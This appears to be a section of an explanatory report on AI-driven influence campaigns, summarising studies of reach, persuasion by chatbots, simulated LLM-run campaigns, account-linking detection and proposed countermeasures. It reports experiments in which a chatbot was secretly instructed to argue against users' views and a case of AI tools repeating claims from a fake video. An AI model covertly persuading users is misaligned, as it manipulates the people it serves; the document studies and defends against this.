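One of the most detailed measurements of reach is of a campaign run by people before modern language models existed. During the 2016 US election, the Internet Research Agency, a company linked to the Russian government, used accounts that posed as Americans. Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, matched survey answers from 1,496 US Twitter users to the posts in their timelines. They estimate that the agency's posts appeared in the timelines of about 32 million Americans.

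That total is misleading because the posts reached people very unevenly. Just 1% of users accounted for 70% of the exposures, and 10% accounted for 98%. An exposure is one post appearing in one person's timeline, whether or not the person read it. In the last month of the election campaign, respondents received an average of 4 posts a day from the Russian accounts, 35 from politicians and 106 from national news media. The median respondent received none from the Russian accounts. Strong Republicans received about nine times as many posts from those accounts as Democrats or independents did, so the influence campaign mostly reached people who already supported its preferred candidate.

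Some operators mainly want to change what people talk about. *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026) describes how Darren Linvill and Patrick Warren of Clemson University measured this for 11 false stories about Ukraine's President Zelenskyy that a Russian campaign spread through influencers. The stories often contained a word that people had rarely used with Zelenskyy's name, such as "Cartier", so the researchers could count the posts on X that contained both. On average, a story made up about 8% of the conversation about Zelenskyy in the week after it appeared. A keyword count doesn't measure belief, and it can include posts that mock or correct a story. Linvill argues that changing the conversation still matters, because policymakers may mistake what people discuss for what they think.

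False stories have also reached people through AI tools. Before the 2026 US midterm elections, Google's and Microsoft's tools repeated claims from a Russia-linked fake video about a Senate candidate, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. People who got the claims from these tools may never have seen the video or the account that posted it, so a count of the video's views would not include them.

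### Changed minds

Language models can change people's minds once a conversation has started. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models on 707 political issues with 76,977 UK adults. A persuasive conversation lasted nine minutes on average and typically moved people's agreement with a statement by 9.4 percentage points. A month later, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

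Fake accounts mostly post short messages, which persuade less than conversations do. In the same experiments, conversations with a model were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a message written by the same model. Giving the model personal information about a participant added less than half a point, so fears about personalized propaganda look exaggerated. The changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

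Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, compared models with ordinary campaign advertising in two experiments covering seven models and 19,145 people. A conversation with a model raised support for letting immigrants without legal status pay the lower college fees of state residents by 20 percentage points, and a campaign video raised it by 13.5. But the video lasted a minute at most, while a typical conversation had seven turns, so some of the difference may come from the extra time and attention.

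In all these experiments, researchers chose a topic and paid people to discuss it. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, let people choose their own topics. They divided 3,160 people into groups. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot secretly instructed to argue against their view of universal basic income (regular government payments to everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and then had a single, openly persuasive conversation.

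The hidden persuasion shifted views by 0.034 standard deviations, which would amount to about 1 percentage point in a hypothetical vote on a basic income of $1,500 a month. The single open conversation shifted views by 0.36 standard deviations, which would amount to about 21 percentage points in the same vote.

The main obstacle was that the subject seldom came up. After five weeks, only a third of the first group had had a conversation that mentioned basic income. The share reached 60% after the researchers added an economic news story and suggested topics to the app. If the chatbot affected only those people, its effect on them was

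0.034 / 0.60 ≈ 0.057 standard deviations

which is still less than a sixth of the effect of one open conversation. Passing mentions therefore seem to persuade much less than a full argument, even among people who receive them. The experiment tested a biased chatbot rather than fake accounts, but operators of fake accounts have a similar problem, since they have to get strangers to stay in a long political discussion.

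### Changed behaviour

An AI conversation can also prompt people to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had models encourage people to sign real petitions, which required a name and an email address. The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points in two experiments with 14,779 UK adults.

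The versions that changed attitudes most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The first experiment compared only 15 versions and the second only eight, so the researchers could have missed a moderate correlation. But the finding is consistent with another result, that attitudes changed mostly among people who did not support the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already did. A campaign could therefore mobilise its supporters without changing anyone's opinion, and an opinion poll would not detect it. However, signing a petition takes little effort, and these participants were paid to take part.

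Outside the laboratory, Eady and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between exposure to the Russian accounts and changes in attitudes, polarisation or voting, including a measure that counted abstentions. They estimated a change in votes for Donald Trump of −0.18 percentage points (90% interval −1.15 to 0.78). The top of that range is about the size of Trump's margin in Wisconsin, though Hillary Clinton would have needed other states too to win the election. The study covers only Twitter and can't establish cause. Its estimates also depend heavily on a few people, since 1% of the sample is about 15 respondents.

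*Analyzing Twitter Users' Behavior Before and After Contact* (2020) did find significant differences in how users behaved before and after contact with the same organisation's accounts. But people may come across such accounts because they are already becoming more politically active, so the contact may not have caused the change.

For the campaigns that AI agents ran in 2026, public reports give numbers of accounts and followers but no measurements of beliefs or votes.

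### Simulated campaigns

Because outsiders can rarely observe a whole campaign, some researchers simulate one. Olejnik, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *IO Factory*, built an artificial social network in which language models control every account. "Civilians" form the audience, and "operators" post on behalf of the campaign, with private guidance from a manager that has no account. Each civilian has scores from 0 to 10 for beliefs such as trust in public institutions. The simulation measures the effect of a post in four steps:

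1. The network's rules determine which civilians see the post.
2. A language model rates the post's relevance, direction and persuasiveness, and gives its confidence in the rating.
3. A formula changes the belief scores of the civilians who saw it.
4. The researchers run the same population without the campaign and subtract any movement that happens anyway.

The formula for the change in one civilian's score is

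Δ = *p* × τ × *u* × *r* × λ × *d* × γ

where *p* is the rated persuasiveness, τ the civilian's trust in the source, *u* how easily that civilian's score moves, *r* a discount for seeing the same post again, λ the general speed of change, *d* the direction and γ the rating model's confidence.

In 13 pairs of runs with 10,000 civilians and 1,000 operators, one campaign raised trust in Russia by 0.130 points and support for eating insects by 0.132. Another lowered trust in public institutions by 0.336. A larger run with 100,000 civilians and 10,000 operators tested only whether the software works at that size.

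The researchers chose the formula that determines how far each post moves the scores, so the results are not evidence about people. If they doubled λ, each post would move the scores twice as far and the same campaign would look about twice as effective. The results are statistically significant, but this means only that the simulation gives similar results when repeated. Olejnik and colleagues state that they do not estimate real persuasion.

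Simulations are more useful for testing detectors, because the researchers know which accounts belong to the campaign. *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (2025) uses a much smaller network, in which 10 of the 50 accounts belong to the campaign, and varies how much those 10 know about one another. At first only the campaign accounts know the campaign's hashtag, so the researchers can follow its spread to other users.

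### Alarm and caution

Paul Nakasone, a former head of the US National Security Agency, said in August 2025 that operators could create and deliver propaganda at a speed and scale "that we've never seen before", according to Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025). Schroeder and colleagues, who defined the AI swarm in *Science*, worry most about false consensus. People judge what is normal partly by what others seem to think, so a large number of accounts that seem independent might influence someone whom no single message would persuade, an effect that experiments with one chatbot do not measure.

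Influence campaigns can cause harm without persuading anyone. Coordinated abuse can drive a journalist or politician out of public life, and masses of fake text can end up in the training data of later models. Some operators may welcome exposure, because it makes people suspect that genuine users are bots.

The evidence so far supports DiResta's doubts about whether these campaigns influence public opinion. The large effects come from conversations that people were paid to have, while the field studies found small or no detectable effects. But we can't infer from the 2016 result what agents will achieve, because the Internet Research Agency had to pay people to write its posts, whereas an agent can hold thousands of conversations at once. If operators find a way to draw people into long discussions, the results from paid conversations will become a better guide to what campaigns can do.

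DiResta urges caution but does not suggest ignoring influence campaigns. In *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research is Good Again*, DiResta (2026) uses X's removal of a Chinese bot network to discuss what the United States lost when it dismantled much of its capacity to study such campaigns.

### Linking accounts

A single fake account can look entirely ordinary. Investigators therefore look for groups of accounts that behave too similarly for coincidence:

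1. They record when each account posts, which links, images and phrases it shares, and whom it follows, answers and reposts.
2. They score how similar each pair of accounts is.
3. They estimate how similar two unrelated accounts would be by chance, and keep only the pairs that are far above that level.
4. They join these pairs into groups, since ten accounts that all resemble one another are stronger evidence than two.
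5. A person reviews each group and looks for an innocent explanation, such as a fan club or a protest.

Suppose two accounts each post in 50 of the roughly 1,000 ten-minute periods in a week. If both posted at random, they would share

50 × 50 / 1,000 = 2.5

periods on average. Only about one pair in 450 million would share 15 or more. But a million accounts form about 500 billion pairs, so some 1,100 unrelated pairs would still match that closely. Real people also sleep at night and react to the same news, which makes coincidences more common. A fair comparison therefore uses accounts from the same time zone that discuss the same subject.

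Detection based on content, timing and network position worked well against bots that copied and pasted. Agents can write the same claim in different words and post at different times, which weakens the signals from content and timing. If they also win followers among real users, their position in the network looks more normal. Writing style is not much help either. The Regulatory Review's *The Regulatory Vacuum in AI-Amplified Influence Operations* (2026) cites research in which AI-written election disinformation was indistinguishable from human journalism in more than half of cases.

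Pro-Russian and pro-Chinese accounts on X already seem to be behaving more like people, according to Two Six Technologies' *More sophistication, less slop*, which uses data from 2024 to 2026. The company, a government contractor, found these accounts with its own detection model, so its data leave out any that behaved enough like people to evade it.

Even when agents behave differently, their shared goal can reveal that they are working together. Olejnik and colleagues suggest looking for accounts that divide up roles, move the same story from source to source, or change tactics together after a setback. These patterns take time to appear, so a short campaign may end before investigators can see them.

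### Why most flags are wrong

As with harmful conversations, most flags are wrong when fake accounts are rare. Suppose that 100 of a platform's million accounts are fake, and that a detector catches 90% of the fake accounts and wrongly flags 1% of the real ones:

- correct flags: 0.90 × 100 = 90
- false flags: 0.01 × 999,900 = 9,999

Fewer than 1% of the flagged accounts are fake. If a reviewer needs ten minutes per account, checking all the flagged accounts takes about 1,700 hours, or most of a working year.

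A second check with the same accuracy would leave 81 fake accounts and about 100 real ones, so 45% of the remaining flags would be right. This works only if the two checks make unrelated mistakes. Supporters of a football club post during the same match and share the same reports, so checks on timing and on links would both flag them. Grouping accounts before the review also helps, because members of one campaign tend to be linked to one another, while many of the false flags are scattered.

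### What the proposed limits cost

Schroeder and colleagues want to make campaigns more expensive and easier to discover. They do not expect any defence to stop every campaign. The table compares five measures.

| Measure | Main cost | Whom it misses | Works against open-weight models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform monitoring with audits | False accusations, review staff | Groups too varied to link | Yes |
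| Labels on suspicious posts | Real users wrongly labelled | People who hear the story elsewhere | Yes |
| Proof of personhood | Privacy, exclusion of people without documents | Real people who post for a campaign | Yes |
| Bans by model providers | Mistaken bans | Operators who switch models | No |
| Disclosure rules | Small for honest users | Operators who ignore the rules | Only if authorities can find the operator |

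Monitoring has the widest coverage because it examines how accounts behave, whichever model wrote the posts. It also does not require the platform to judge what is true. But fake accounts inflate the activity figures that platforms sell to advertisers, so platforms have a reason not to search for them thoroughly. Schroeder and colleagues therefore propose mandatory monitoring with public audits, and suggest barring noncompliant platforms from advertising markets or app stores. They acknowledge that a government could use these powers against platforms it dislikes. Independent auditors would need access to the data to show whether the detector or the government is treating some users unfairly.

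Labels leave more of the choice to users, who could hide suspicious posts or only read the explanation. But if the system learns from users' reports, a swarm could report its opponents and approve its own posts. Labels also don't reach people who hear a false story offline, such as on the radio. In their paper on Africa, Schroeder and colleagues note that only 36% of people in the region used the internet in 2025 and that radio was the most widely used source of news.

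Proof of personhood requires evidence that a human is behind an account. It would make large networks harder to build, but millions of internet users have no identity documents, and dissidents may depend on anonymity. Schroeder and colleagues suggest letting people verify themselves once and still post anonymously, with repeat checks to catch stolen accounts. They also mention a symbolic fee. At $1 per account each month, 1,000 accounts would cost an operator $1,000, which might deter a spammer but not a state. Neither measure affects influencers who spread a story under their own names, as in the campaign against Zelenskyy.

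Bans by model providers can interrupt a campaign, but operators who switch to an open-weight model may lose little persuasive power. In 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, training for persuasion raised the effect of Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model small enough to run on a laptop, from about 6 to 9 percentage points. That made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

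Disclosure rules are in force in the EU and some US states, including California, which prohibits using bots to influence a vote without disclosing that they are bots. US federal authorities act case by case. Covert operators have already decided to deceive people, so these rules are unlikely to change their plans. The rules matter more for companies with a known address and paying clients, because regulators can fine those companies.

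Commercial operators are also vulnerable to measures that reduce their income. Schroeder and colleagues suggest denying advertising revenue to content that swarms spread, discounting fake engagement when platforms rank posts and share revenue, and publishing audited figures for bot traffic. These steps could hurt firms that sell influence or run fake news sites for profit, but they would have little effect on a state that pays for its own campaign.

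The riskiest proposal is to answer swarms with defensive agents that post corrections. Schroeder and colleagues would allow this only with clear labels, independent oversight and public criteria for what counts as manipulation, because a government could use the same agents to drown out its critics. Even agents used in good faith could crowd out human users if they posted too much, so the researchers would use them only after investigators have verified a campaign.
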